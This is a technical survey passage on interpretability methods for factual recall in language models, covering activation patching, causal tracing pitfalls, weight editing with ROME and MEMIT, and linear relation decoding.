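Heimersheim and Nanda use two simple circuits to show why restoring a component and damaging it can give different results. If the answer requires both component A and component B, restoring A alone fails because B is still corrupted, but damaging A alone destroys the answer. If either component is enough, restoring A recovers the answer, but damaging A has no effect because B still works. Some models also have backup components that become active only when another fails, which makes the damaged component look less important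 than it is.

The first circuit can shift the apparent depth of a fact. For example, if "Needle" is one token and attention brings "Space" to its position at layer 5, restoring the state at "Needle" after layer 2 barely helps, because attention then adds a corrupted "Space" to it. Restoring it after layer 5 works. But damaging the state at layer 2 already ruins the answer, since the model can't identify the tower from "Space" alone. So for the same computation, restoring suggests that the state at "Needle" matters from layer 5, while damaging suggests that it matters from the very start.

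A restored state also includes what all the layers below it computed. In another toy example from Heimersheim and Nanda, an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the pair into "Prize". Restoring the neuron's output is enough to bring back "Prize", because the neuron computed that output from both words in the clean run. Restoring only the head's output fails because "Peace" is still corrupted. Damaging shows that the head, the neuron and both words all matter. Similarly, if restoring a layer-15 state brings back the answer in a trace, that doesn't mean layer 15 itself did anything important.

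The damaged run also yields the direct effect, which is the influence of the subject that bypasses the chosen state. If $P_{h_*}$ is the probability of the answer in a clean run with that one state corrupted, then

$$\mathrm{DE}(h) = P_{h_*} - P_*$$

Suppose that "Seattle" still has a probability of 0.85 after the damage, which makes the direct effect 0.849. This and the earlier indirect effect of 0.459 add up to more than the total effect of 0.922, because either route can supply much of the answer's probability by itself. The two effects therefore can't be read as shares of the total. Meng and colleagues found the direct effect noisy and uninformative.

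A failed restoration is weak evidence that a state is irrelevant. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives three other explanations: the clean state may not fit the corrupted context, several circuits may do the same job, or the information may be spread beyond the restored vector. It recommends combining restoration with damage, and with controls that patch unrelated states. Many studies use only one direction. Zhang and Nanda tested only restoration, and *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for models that score other models' answers, uses damage by default.

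### Probability or logit difference

The logit difference is the logit of the right answer minus that of a chosen wrong one, such as "Seattle" minus "Paris". Each layer adds to the residual stream, so it can raise this difference by roughly the same amount whatever the starting logits (apart from the effect of the final normalisation). How much the same addition changes the probability depends heavily on the starting logits. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40.

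In the invented trace below, the model chooses only between "Seattle" and "Paris". The logit difference is −6 in the corrupted run and 2 in the clean run. Each row shows the result of restoring the hidden state at the answer position after a different layer.

| Layer restored | Logit difference | Recovery by logit difference | Probability of "Seattle" | Recovery by probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
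| 24 | −6 | 0 | 0.002 | 0 |
| 28 | −4 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 32 | −2 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| 36 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 40 | 2 | 1 | 0.88 | 1 |

The logit difference recovers steadily and reaches the halfway point at layer 32. The answer's probability barely recovers before layer 32 and doesn't pass the halfway point until shortly before layer 36.

Heimersheim and Nanda give a real example from GPT-2 medium involving the Eiffel Tower. Around layer 17, a modest rise in the logit difference corresponded to a jump in the probability of "Paris", which then levelled off. The rank of "Paris" changed abruptly around layer 15 and otherwise hardly changed. Someone relying on any one of these measures could easily mistake a gradual process for a sudden event.

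The measure can also change which token looks important. Zhang and Nanda added up the effects of MLP outputs over all layers, then compared the last subject token with the tokens in the middle of the subject. With counterfactual prompts, the last token's total was 4.33 times as large by probability but only 1.22 times as large by logit difference. With noise, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the middle tokens mattered more by logit difference. Probability likely exaggerates the last token's lead because it magnifies the effects of the patches that come closest to restoring the answer. The claim that facts form specifically at the last subject token is therefore somewhat less secure than the original heat maps suggest.

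Probability can also hide components that make the right answer less likely. In the corrupted Space Needle run, "Seattle" has a probability of only 0.001, so restoring such a component can lower it by at most 0.001, while the logit difference has no lower limit.

For these reasons, Zhang and Nanda prefer the logit difference, as do Heimersheim and Nanda. But a patch that only disrupts the model may lower the logit of the wrong answer, which increases the difference and looks like recovery. Checking the two logits separately reveals this.

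Researchers also have to choose the wrong answer carefully. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) takes it from CounterFact, the dataset that Meng and colleagues built. For "Virginia State Route 33 is located in", the right answer is "Virginia" and the wrong one is "Milan". A layer that only established that the road is American would widen the difference between the two answers. It would widen the difference much less if the wrong answer were "Ohio", so the fact might appear to form in a later layer.

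### One layer or a window of layers

Restoring a single MLP output usually changes little, so the original experiment restored ten at a time, and Hase and colleagues restore five by default.

Patching a window of layers makes the result less precise. The window that Meng and colleagues plot at layer 17 covers layers 13 to 22. If layer 17 alone were responsible for a fact, all ten windows centred on layers 12 to 21 would include it, and the plot would show a broad plateau instead of a spike. So a reader can't tell from such a plateau whether one layer or all ten were responsible.

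Zhang and Nanda found that restoring the MLP outputs in a window of layers together has a larger effect than restoring each separately and adding up the results. In GPT-2 XL with noise, the peak was 1.40 times as high for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. The peak from single layers, at layer 15, was fairly weak. Zhang and Nanda suggest that a window keeps corrupted information from re-entering between the restored layers, or that the layers do something together that none can do alone. If the second explanation is right, the window's result would be a real joint effect, but still not evidence about the layer at its centre.

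They advise trying single layers first. This can work if the corruption is suitable. Li and Janson used their trained constant and found that attention layers 30, 32 and 34 each recovered more than 8% at the answer position, far more than the neighbouring layers. A window centred on layer 32 would have combined the effects of all three.

### Which facts go into the average

A model can complete a factual prompt correctly without knowing the fact, for instance by guessing that a person with a Swedish-sounding name was born in Sweden. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) examined the 1,209 CounterFact prompts that GPT-2 XL answers correctly. They judged that the model probably relies on such shortcuts for 510 of them, and that 365 concern subjects too obscure for it to have memorised.

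They then built separate sets of prompts for exact recall, shortcuts, guesses and ordinary text. The shortcut prompts use invented people, about whom the model can't have learned anything. Causal tracing again pointed to the middle MLPs for exact recall, but for shortcuts and guesses the late MLPs at the answer position were critical. A set of prompts with many easily guessed answers could therefore make facts seem to form later than they do.

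Patching also pointed to the middle MLPs on ordinary text, where the next word is not a fact. This makes it harder to treat the early site as a sign of factual recall in particular. The prompt set for exact recall in GPT-2 XL is also fairly narrow, with 1,322 prompts about only 191 facts.

An average can hide large differences between facts, even among those the model knows. For each fact, Meng and colleagues found the ten-layer window of MLP outputs, at any token position, that best restored the answer. Restoring these windows raised the answer's probability to 23.6% on average, close to the 27.0% in the clean run. The single window that worked best across the whole sample, at the last subject token, raised it to only 15.0%. Choosing the best of many windows for each fact inflates the 23.6% figure, but some of the gap comes from facts whose strongest effect is at a different location. The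 decisive token was "Windows" in "Windows Media Player" and "Mitsubishi" in "Mitsubishi Electric".

The depth of the strongest effect also varies. Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J and found that many had their largest effect outside the layers that editing methods usually target (4 to 9), for example at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) also found the pattern less stable than the original paper suggests. In some of its traces, the effect of MLP outputs peaked at layers 30 to 35, after the attention peak at about layer 25, which reverses the usual order.

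## Does a patching effect show that the layer computes or stores the fact?

If a layer stores the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle, editing that layer should be the best way to make the model answer "Paris". Meng and colleagues used this reasoning to choose which layers to edit. The same reasoning provides a test of causal tracing that doesn't rely on patching. Hase and colleagues checked, fact by fact, whether edits work best in the layers where tracing finds the largest effects.

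### How a weight edit changes a fact

ROME, the editing method of Meng and colleagues, changes the second of an MLP's two matrices, $W$. When the model reads the last token of "Space Needle", the first half of the MLP produces a vector $k$ that identifies the subject, and $W$ turns $k$ into the MLP's output. ROME finds an output $v$ that would make the model answer "Paris", then adds a correction built from two vectors, $a$ and $b$:

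$$W' = W + a\,b^{\top}, \qquad W'k = v$$

One way to meet the condition is to set $a = v - Wk$ and scale $b$ so that $b^{\top}k = 1$. For any other input $x$, the output changes by $a\,(b^{\top}x)$. ROME therefore uses statistics from a large body of text to choose $b$ so that $b^{\top}x$ is large for this subject and small for most other inputs.

### Tracing hardly predicts where an edit works

Hase and colleagues took the 652 facts they had traced in GPT-J and edited each one separately at nine of the model's 28 layers. In one example, the edit had to place the Autonomous University of Madrid in Sweden. They measured success with a rewrite score:

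$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the new, false answer. If an edit raised the probability of "Sweden" from 0.02 to 0.90 (invented numbers), the score would be 0.88 / 0.98, or about 0.90. For the same fact and layer, they also computed the recovery from restoring five neighbouring MLP outputs, at the token where this had the largest effect.

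The correlation between recovery and rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of edit layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, recovery alone explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%.

These percentages overstate the contrast. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer except the last, so there was very little variation for tracing to predict. Most of the variance that the edit layer explains probably comes from layer 28, the last layer, where an edit to the subject's state comes too late to reach the answer position. The result is therefore stronger evidence that ROME works at almost any layer than that tracing points to bad layers.

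But this ceiling doesn't fully explain why tracing added so little. Hase and colleagues also scored the edits on paraphrases of the prompt. The edit layer explained only 27.9% of the variance in those scores, leaving much more unexplained, yet adding recovery raised the figure by only 2.4 percentage points.

They then tried other kinds of edit, in case tracing was relevant to one of them. They made each kind of edit with ROME, with MEMIT (a related method that spreads the change over five layers), and with ordinary training restricted to one layer or to five.

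| Kind of edit | Goal | Most that tracing added to the explained variance |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Make the model give a chosen false answer | 0.2 points |
| Tracing reversal | Make it give the answer it gave when noise hid the subject | 1.5 points |
| Fact erasure | Make the right answer less likely | 0.3 points |
| Fact amplification | Make the right answer more likely | 1.1 points |
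| Fact forcing | Make it give the right answer despite noise on the subject | 3.2 points |

Fact forcing has little practical use, but of the five editing tasks it most closely resembles causal tracing. Even for fact forcing, the choice of edit layer predicted how well an edit worked far better than the tracing effect did.

Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, because a fact spread over many layers might be easy to edit at any of them. For these 74 facts, tracing added only 0.2 points for ROME. They got similar results with GPT-2 XL, a second dataset, and a different way of locating facts, which sets MLP outputs to zero.

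### Why editing and tracing can disagree

Hase and colleagues suggest that the two methods serve different purposes. Researchers use tracing to find which hidden states carry information about the fact while the model processes a prompt, and editing to find where changing the weights would best alter the answer.

Hase and colleagues also suggest that an edit can override a fact from a layer that doesn't normally supply it. The residual stream makes this plausible. If an edited MLP at layer 3 adds a strong signal for "Paris" to the subject's state, that signal stays in the stream while later layers add their usual evidence for "Seattle", and it can outweigh that evidence if it is large enough. An edit at layer 20 can likewise outweigh what earlier layers added, provided attention still reads the subject's state afterwards. They still find this somewhat puzzling, because later layers depend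 on receiving the right input and swapping a transformer's layers badly damages the model. Another possible explanation is redundancy, with several layers able to supply the same fact.

The traces can be right despite the disagreement. They correctly suggested the last subject token as a place to edit, since ROME works better there on average than at other tokens. But the disagreement removes one common argument for believing the traces. Meng and colleagues took successful edits in the middle MLPs as support for their claim that these MLPs recall facts. If edits succeed in nearly every layer, success in one layer is very weak evidence that the fact is stored there.

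### A patch can restore an answer without supplying it

A different experiment shows how a patch can bring back the right answer even though the copied state doesn't contain it. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, trained Pythia-410M, a small model with 24 layers, on invented countries and their capitals, stated only in the form "The capital of X is Y." Afterwards, the model completed "The capital of X is" correctly for 99.5% of the facts tested, but it never gave the right answer after "- Capital of X:".

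The model had clearly learned the facts, so the problem was how it responded to the prompt. A second copy was first trained on other facts phrased in five ways, such as questions and short labels. Both copies then received the same training on the new facts, but the second answered the list-style prompt correctly 97.7% of the time.

Jang and colleagues returned to the first copy and patched the hidden state at the answer position. The target run used the failing prompt, "- Capital of X:", and the source run used "The capital of X is" or one of several other prompts. The table gives the percentage of facts for which the model then produced the capital of X.

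| Source of the hidden state | Embedding | After layer 2 | After layer 4 | After layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The capital of" the same country "is" | 94.8 | 96.3 | 96.3 | 77.9 |
| "The capital of" another country "is" | 94.8 | 95.8 | 95.1 | 70.1 |
| A prompt about a currency | 94.8 | 96.1 | 94.6 | 75.7 |
| A prompt about a population | 94.8 | 95.9 | 92.8 | 73.5 |
| "The weather today is" | 94.8 | 89.5 | 73.4 | 1.8 |
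| Random vector of the same length | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second row shows that the answer has not formed at the answer position by layer 4, although the first row alone could easily suggest that it has. A state copied from another country restored the capital of X almost as often, even though nothing in that state could identify X. If the copied state had contained a finished answer, the model would have named the other country's capital.

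The target run still had the name of X at an earlier position, so the later layers could retrieve its capital from there. The patch only had to trigger this retrieval at the answer position. At layer 4, patching in the right country's state did only 1.2 percentage points better than patching in another country's. By layer 6 the difference was 7.8 points, so information specific to the fact may have started to matter.

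In the first column, the patch only replaces ":" with "is", because at the embedding the answer position holds only the last token. Rewriting the prompt to end in "is" gave the same 94.8%. After six layers, the state at "is" from a sentence about the weather was no longer enough, but a state from a question about some country still worked. Much of what these states supplied lay along a single direction, which Jang and colleagues computed from the difference between "The value of X is" and "The value of X:". Neither prompt mentions a capital, but adding this direction to the failing run raised accuracy from 0% to 92.1%.

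Patching in both directions would not have exposed the mistake. When Jang and colleagues copied the answer-position state from the failing prompt into the working one, accuracy fell from 99.7% to 2.3%. So the state was both sufficient to restore the answer and necessary for it, but not because it held the fact.

The random vector would not have exposed it either, because a random vector at full length probably just breaks the run. When the same team patched one into Qwen2.5-1.5B, which already answered 60.3% of the list-style prompts, accuracy fell to zero. The random vector's complete failure is therefore very weak evidence that the other results are specific.

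As when testing a decoder, the most useful control is a normal state from the wrong fact. The expected result depends on the experiment. If patching a state from Merkel into a prompt about Bill Gates changes "English" to "German", patching in a state from Emmanuel Macron should change it to "French". In causal tracing, where noise hides the Space Needle, a state from the Louvre should not restore "Seattle". Any recovery it does produce isn't specific to the Space Needle.

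The size of the effect may not carry over to facts that large models learn from ordinary text, because Jang and colleagues used models of at most 1.5 billion parameters and created the retrieval failure through their choice of training data. But the error in reasoning could occur with any model, whenever the target run still contains an intact subject.

### States the model never reaches

A patch can also produce the right answer by a route that the model never normally uses. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily a patch creates an unnatural state. Suppose that all normal states lie within a circle of radius 1, with (1, 0) and (0, 1) on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle, 1.41 from the centre. Grant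 and colleagues also tested three common methods that alter or reconstruct part of a hidden state in real models, and all three moved the state away from its normal distribution.

This divergence is harmless if the later layers are unaffected by it, but misleading if it activates a pathway that normal runs don't use. Grant and colleagues stress that whether it matters depends on the claim. A researcher who only wants to control the output may not care which pathway a patch uses, but someone tracing how the model recalls a fact has to care.

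Replacing a whole hidden state is less risky than replacing part of it, because the model produced that whole state in some run. The state may still be combined with others it would not normally occur with, as when causal tracing puts a clean state among noisy ones.

### The argument over an interpretability illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a way in which partial patches can mislead. Instead of a whole vector, some researchers patch only its component along one direction, $d$, which they have trained to produce the desired change in the output. If $d$ has length 1, the patched state is

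$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_{\text{target}} + \left(d^{\top}h_{\text{source}} - d^{\top}h_{\text{target}}\right)d$$

Their toy network takes a number $x$, computes the hidden state $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second number plus the third. The output therefore always equals $x$ and comes entirely from the third number. The first number has no effect on the output, and the second could affect it but is always zero.

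Now take a target run with $x = 1$ and a source run with $x = 5$, and patch along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, matching the source run. The patch does this by using the difference in the first number, which the output ignores, to change the second number, which is otherwise 0. Its success therefore doesn't show that the network stores its input along this direction.

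This can happen in an MLP. In GPT-2 small, for example, the second matrix maps 3,072 numbers to 768, so at least three quarters of the input dimensions have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues looked for the problem in factual recall by training directions inside the MLPs of GPT-2 XL. Patching along such a direction from a prompt about the Colosseum could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When they removed the part of the direction that has no effect on the second matrix's output, the patch stopped working. Replacing the MLP's entire internal state also had almost no effect, which is hard to explain if the MLP held the location.

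They connect this to the editing results. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, they could closely approximate ROME edits by changing the MLP's internal state along one direction. These approximations also relied on the ignored part. Without it, every rewrite score fell below 0.001. An edit may therefore succeed by creating a path through an MLP that had no role in recalling the fact, which would explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in so many layers.

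In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to the word "illusion". They see such directions as real properties of how a network represents information. They also argue that the test for illusions can reject a genuine direction. In the toy network, the genuine direction is (0, 0, 1). When they remove the part of it that doesn't affect the output, the patch raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of to 5.

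That figure depends on how the direction is scaled. Wu and colleagues use the shortened direction as it is, but the patching formula requires a length of 1. Rescaling brings the output back to 5 for both the genuine and the misleading direction. Without rescaling, the misleading direction gives 2.6 and so looks better than the genuine one. Either way, the test fails to distinguish the two in this tiny network, which partly supports the objection. The test is more informative in a real MLP, where the remaining part of a direction can affect hundreds of output dimensions in different ways.

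Wu and colleagues' stronger objection to the factual experiment is that Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. With only one pair to fit, training can probably find a direction that turns "Paris" into "Rome" at many places in the model, and that direction needn't work for any other fact. Wu and colleagues recommend training on many examples and testing on new ones.

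This is a good reason to doubt that the directions reveal anything general about factual recall. But it is also another way for a patch to succeed at a layer that doesn't store the fact, so it doesn't support the inference that Makelov and colleagues criticize. The two sides disagree more about cases where a whole MLP seems irrelevant but a direction inside it has an effect. The MLP could contain two real signals that normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues think this is possible but unlikely to happen in every MLP where such directions exist. They also found a direction that had an effect in GPT-2 small after replacing an MLP's weights with random numbers, which makes a learned signal an even less likely explanation.

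They advise patching the residual stream, because everything that earlier layers have computed at a position must pass through it. When GPT-2 small had to choose between "John" and "Mary", patching along a direction in the residual stream reduced its preference for the right name by 141%, where anything over 100% reverses the preference. The reduction was still 128% after removing the part of the direction that the model ignores. For a direction inside the same layer's MLP, removing the ignored part shrank the reduction from 47% to 14%.

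### Can a test detect the wrong pathway?

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which successful patches use the wrong pathway. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added pathways to four models with up to 7 billion parameters so that they could identify such patches. The added pathways stayed inactive on every normal prompt in the tests, but an unnatural state could activate them. If turning a pathway off reversed the result of a patch, the patch had depended on that pathway. The tasks were choosing a pronoun and matching a verb to its subject, so the results apply only indirectly to facts.

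On the pronoun task, a patched state's distance from the model's normal states was a poor guide to whether the patch succeeded through a planted pathway. Two standard distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46 at identifying such successes, where 0.5 is chance. If anything, these patched states were closer to normal than those from genuine successes.

When Liu and Chen trained a direction on the pronoun task with one of the three more visible kinds of planted pathway present, most of the effect came from that pathway in 81% to 100% of the direction's successes. A trained direction's high success rate is therefore not good evidence that the model normally uses that direction.

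Liu and Chen had more success with a test of the later layers. It reruns the patched model while keeping each neuron in those layers within the range it shows in normal runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the answer's lead disappears. When they applied this test to the original models, no successful patch of a whole hidden state depended heavily on neurons outside their normal range. This is reassuring for the simple patches used in most factual tracing. But the test detected at most 2.6% of the successes that used planted pathways whose neurons each stayed within their normal range. It also covers only MLP neurons at the final position.

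Comparing a patch with one at a neighbouring position can at least rule out general disruption. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) studies how models produce a stated level of confidence. In Gemma 3, patched states had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals, and their lengths stayed within the normal range. Patching the next token position shifted the states by a similar amount but had a markedly different effect on the stated confidence. Disruption alone should have had similar effects at both positions. Given Liu and Chen's results, though, staying close to normal states doesn't show that a patch worked through the normal pathway.

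### Errors in the code

Some patching effects come from programming mistakes. Marín (2026), in *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, added either a correct or an incorrect one-word answer to each of 300 questions. He then copied hidden states from the correct run into the incorrect run, one layer at a time, and measured how much the correct answer's logit recovered. In StableLM-2, recovery was about 1 or higher at every layer, including the first, and averaged 1.38 on one group of questions.

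Marín considered this profile impossible and found a likely cause. StableLM-2 stores its layers under a different name from the other models, and the code that handled this name had matched the saved states to the wrong layers, so it inserted nearly finished states everywhere. He excluded the model from his causal conclusions and rewrote the code to save and insert states through the same mechanism. An earlier version had also failed without an error message, because two pieces of code that intercepted the same layer called each other and could produce invalid numbers.

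The diagnosis is probably right about the fault but wrong about what a correct patch would show. As Marín describes the experiment, the two runs differ only in their last token. Replacing that token's state at the first layer replaces the incorrect word with the correct one, so recovery should be exactly 1. It should also be 1 at every later layer, because all earlier positions are identical in the two runs. An average of 1.38 is still a clear sign of an error, but so is the average of about 0 for LLaMA-2 13B, which Marín treats as valid and uses as evidence against a single decisive layer. Unless the code differs from the description, that conclusion is also unreliable.

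It would have helped to work out in advance which values the architecture fixes exactly, because a result that differs from one of them is always a mistake. Recovery above 1 can be correct, since a patch can restore a component that favours the answer while a component that opposes it stays corrupted.

### Checks for a causal claim

Code checks take the least effort and should come first, because an error in the code invalidates everything else. Which other checks are needed depends on the claim. Showing that a state carries the fact requires the wrong-fact control, and showing that a particular layer computed it also requires a comparison with the layer below.

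| Check | Expected result if the claim is right | Failure it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Put a run's own hidden state back | The output doesn't change | Code that disturbs the run |
| Patch the answer position after the last layer | The source run's output, exactly | A wrong layer or position |
| Use a state from another fact | The other fact's answer, or no recovery if noise hides the subject | A patch that only restores a way of retrieving |
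| Patch a neighbouring position | A much smaller effect | General disruption |
| Remove the part of a direction that the next weights ignore | A similar effect | A dormant pathway |
| Keep later neurons within their normal range | The answer keeps its lead | Some unnatural pathways |
| Test a trained direction on new facts | A similar success rate | A direction that fits only its training examples |
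| Patch the state one layer earlier | A clearly smaller effect | Crediting a layer with what earlier layers computed |
| Make the same edit at other layers | Clearly worse results | Taking a place where an edit works for the place where the fact is stored |

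## At what depth do factual answers form?

In the usual account of factual recall, early MLPs add facts about the subject and later attention selects one. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traces these steps layer by layer and finds a third step between them, in which information about the relation reaches the answer position. With the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", MLPs at "Music" promote words such as "Apple", "iPod" and "cloud", and attention at "by" later retrieves "Apple".

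Geva and colleagues studied GPT-2 XL (48 layers) and GPT-J (28 layers). For each model, they used about 1,200 CounterFact prompts that it completes correctly.

### When does the subject reach the answer position?

Only attention moves information between positions, so blocking it shows when the answer position needs the subject. Attention turns a score $s_{T,c}$ for each earlier position $c$ into a weight. Attention knockout adds minus infinity to the scores of chosen positions, which makes their weights exactly zero:

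$$w_{T,c} = \frac{e^{s_{T,c}+M_{T,c}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{T,j}+M_{T,j}}}, \qquad M_{T,c} = \begin{cases} -\infty & \text{if } c \text{ is blocked}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Information blocked in one layer could still cross in the next, so Geva and colleagues blocked it in nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. Cutting off the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%. The largest drop from cutting off the remaining tokens, which express the relation, was 35% to 45% and came in earlier layers.

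Part of the drop is unrelated to facts, because both models depend heavily on the first token of a prompt, whatever that token is, and the subject often comes first. When the researchers left the first token unblocked, the largest drop for the subject shrank from 60% to 40%, but the two peaks stayed in the same order.

### What does the subject's hidden state contain by then?

To measure how much the model has added about a subject, Geva and colleagues apply the logit lens to the hidden state at its last token and take the 50 highest-scoring tokens. They compare these with $A_s$, the less common words in Wikipedia paragraphs that mention the subject. The attribute rate is the share that match:

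$$\text{attribute rate} = \frac{|\,\text{top 50 tokens} \cap A_s\,|}{50}$$

For GPT-2 XL, $A_s$ contains on average about 1,150 of the model's roughly 50,000 tokens, so a random list would have a rate of around 2%. The rate at the last subject position rose through the layers to nearly 50%, well above the rate at other positions. For the ice hockey player Mark Messier, the top tokens at layer 25 of GPT-2 XL were mostly fragments like "Jr" and "Sr". By layer 35 they included "hockey", "NHL" and "Rangers".

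The logit lens also gets more reliable with depth, which could by itself make the curve rise. Geva and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the rate keeps rising in the last few layers, where the lens works best. When they set ten consecutive early MLP outputs at the subject to zero, the rate at layer 40 fell by about 88%. Doing the same to attention outputs lowered it by less than 30%. This supports the claim that MLPs add the facts, although removing ten early MLPs may also damage the hidden state more generally.

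### When does attention extract the answer?

For the last step, Geva and colleagues projected the output of each attention sublayer at the answer position directly onto the vocabulary. They counted an extraction if the highest-scoring token matched the model's final prediction. The table shows the share of prompts with an extraction in at least one layer.

| Output examined | What the answer position could not attend to | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
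|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Nothing blocked | 68.2% | 76.7% |
| Attention | The subject | 30.2% | 27.8% |
| Attention | Everything outside the subject | 31.5% | 45.6% |
| Attention | Everything except the last subject token and itself | 44.4% | 34.8% |
| MLP | Nothing blocked | 31.3% | 41% |

Attention is therefore the main route, but not the only one. For about a third of the GPT-2 XL prompts, no attention sublayer extracted the answer, perhaps because several sublayers each supplied part of it.

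Extraction also does more than copy an answer that has already formed. The right answer had an average rank of about 1,000 in the subject states that attention read from, though a few very bad ranks can dominate such an average. Geva and colleagues found a single attention head whose weights link the subject to the answer for 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J. One such head, in layer 37 of GPT-2 XL, links "iPod" to "Apple". About 150 heads in that model contain such links, mostly in layers 24 to 45. So attention weights seem to store some facts, which complicates the idea that MLPs store the facts and attention only moves them.

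### Reading a relation with a linear map

If the subject's state already contains many facts, a simple function might read out the one that a relation asks for. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, built one linear map for each of 47 relations, such as a person's native language. The map takes the hidden state $h_s^{(\ell)}$ at the last subject token and estimates the final hidden state at the answer position:

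$$\hat{h}_T^{(L)} = \beta\, W_r\, h_s^{(\ell)} + b_r, \qquad W_r = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial h_T^{(L)}}{\partial h_s^{(\ell)}}\right]$$

The matrix $W_r$ is a Jacobian, as in the Jacobian lens, but averaged over eight prompts about a single relation instead of a thousand unrelated texts. The constant $b_r$ is the average difference between the true final state and $W_r h_s^{(\ell)}$ over the same prompts. The map tends to underestimate how much answers differ between subjects, so Hernandez and colleagues multiply $W_r h_s^{(\ell)}$ by $\beta$, which they set to 2.25 for GPT-J.

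They then checked how often the map and the full model gave the same top token for new subjects. They also ran the map backwards to try to change the model's answers. For example, they calculated what change to the state at "Davis" should turn Miles Davis's instrument from "trumpet" into "guitar", and made that change during a run. The table gives some results for GPT-J.

| Relation | Possible answers | Layer used, of 28 | Map agrees with model | Edit succeeds |
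|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country's capital | 24 | 3 | 88% | 99% |
| Country's largest city | 24 | 10 | 92% | 99% |
| Person's sport | 5 | 6 | 76% | 94% |
| Person's native language | 30 | 6 | 65% | 87% |
| Company's headquarters | 163 | 6 | 21% | 49% |
| Person's father | 968 | 8 | 7% | 28% |
| Company's chief executive | 287 | 6 | 6% | 31% |

Hernandez and colleagues chose each layer because edits worked best there, so the layer numbers don't mark where a fact first appears. A country's capital is often also its largest city, yet the layers chosen for these two relations are 3 and 10. Edits succeeded 99% of the time at both, so many layers probably work about equally well, and small differences determine which works best.

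The map's success at layer 3 shows that the state there determines the answer in a nearly linear way. As with Patchscopes, the name of the capital need not be in the state yet, because the derivatives in $W_r$ summarise what the 25 later layers do when the prompt asks for a capital. The early layers contribute something, since maps built on the subject's raw embedding did much worse.

### Do later layers erase the fact?

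For a person's sport, the map worked from about layer 7 to layer 17 of GPT-J and then failed abruptly. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that at that depth the model overwrites facts about the subject with information for predicting the next word. As evidence, they note that the map kept improving in later layers when they removed the relation from the prompt, leaving only lines such as "LeBron James basketball".

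A simpler explanation is that attention may already have carried the relevant information to the answer position by layer 17. Changing the subject's state after that would have little effect on the answer, so the derivatives would shrink towards zero whatever the state contains. In the prompts without a relation, the answer directly follows the name, so the last subject position is also the answer position and the information doesn't have to move. The attribute rate also supports this explanation, because it kept rising at the last subject position in GPT-J's later layers, but it counts all kinds of attributes, so information about the sport could still have faded.

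### Why some relations are unreadable

GPT-J can name the fathers of about 200 people in the dataset, but the linear map almost never produces the same names. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, found the same contrast in OLMo-3-7B, a newer open model. The map's answers matched the model's for 87.5% of capitals and 7.5% of fathers.

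They tested whether the linear map's success depends on the relation or on what the subject's state makes prominent. Their entity lens averages Jacobians over subjects of one type, such as countries, in the prompt "{} is known for", so it is computed without the relation. It still predicted which relations the linear map could read, with a rank correlation of 0.74 across 28 relations. The correlation was about as strong after they controlled for how common the answer tokens were and how many subjects shared an answer.

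People who play a sport are usually known partly for that sport, but not for their father's name. A low score for fathers at layer 8 may therefore mean that the fact is only weakly represented there, or that it can only be recovered non-linearly. Prominence doesn't fully explain the scores, however. The map did even worse on fathers, mothers and chief executives than the entity lens predicted, and these relations have hundreds of possible answers.

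High scores can also be misleading. When asked where a person studied, OLMo-3-7B began its answer with "University" for 54 of 91 people, so a map could score well on first tokens without identifying the institution.

### When the answer becomes a word

Information about a fact is available at the answer position well before the layers where the model can output the answer. Lei and Cooper (2025), in *The Representation and Recall of Interwoven Structured Knowledge in LLMs*, gave Llama models prompts about chemical elements, such as "The atomic number of Mg is". They trained a linear probe at each layer to predict the number from the last token's hidden state, and the probes did well in the middle layers. In Llama 3 8B, though, the logit lens gave the token "12" a noticeable probability only in much later layers.

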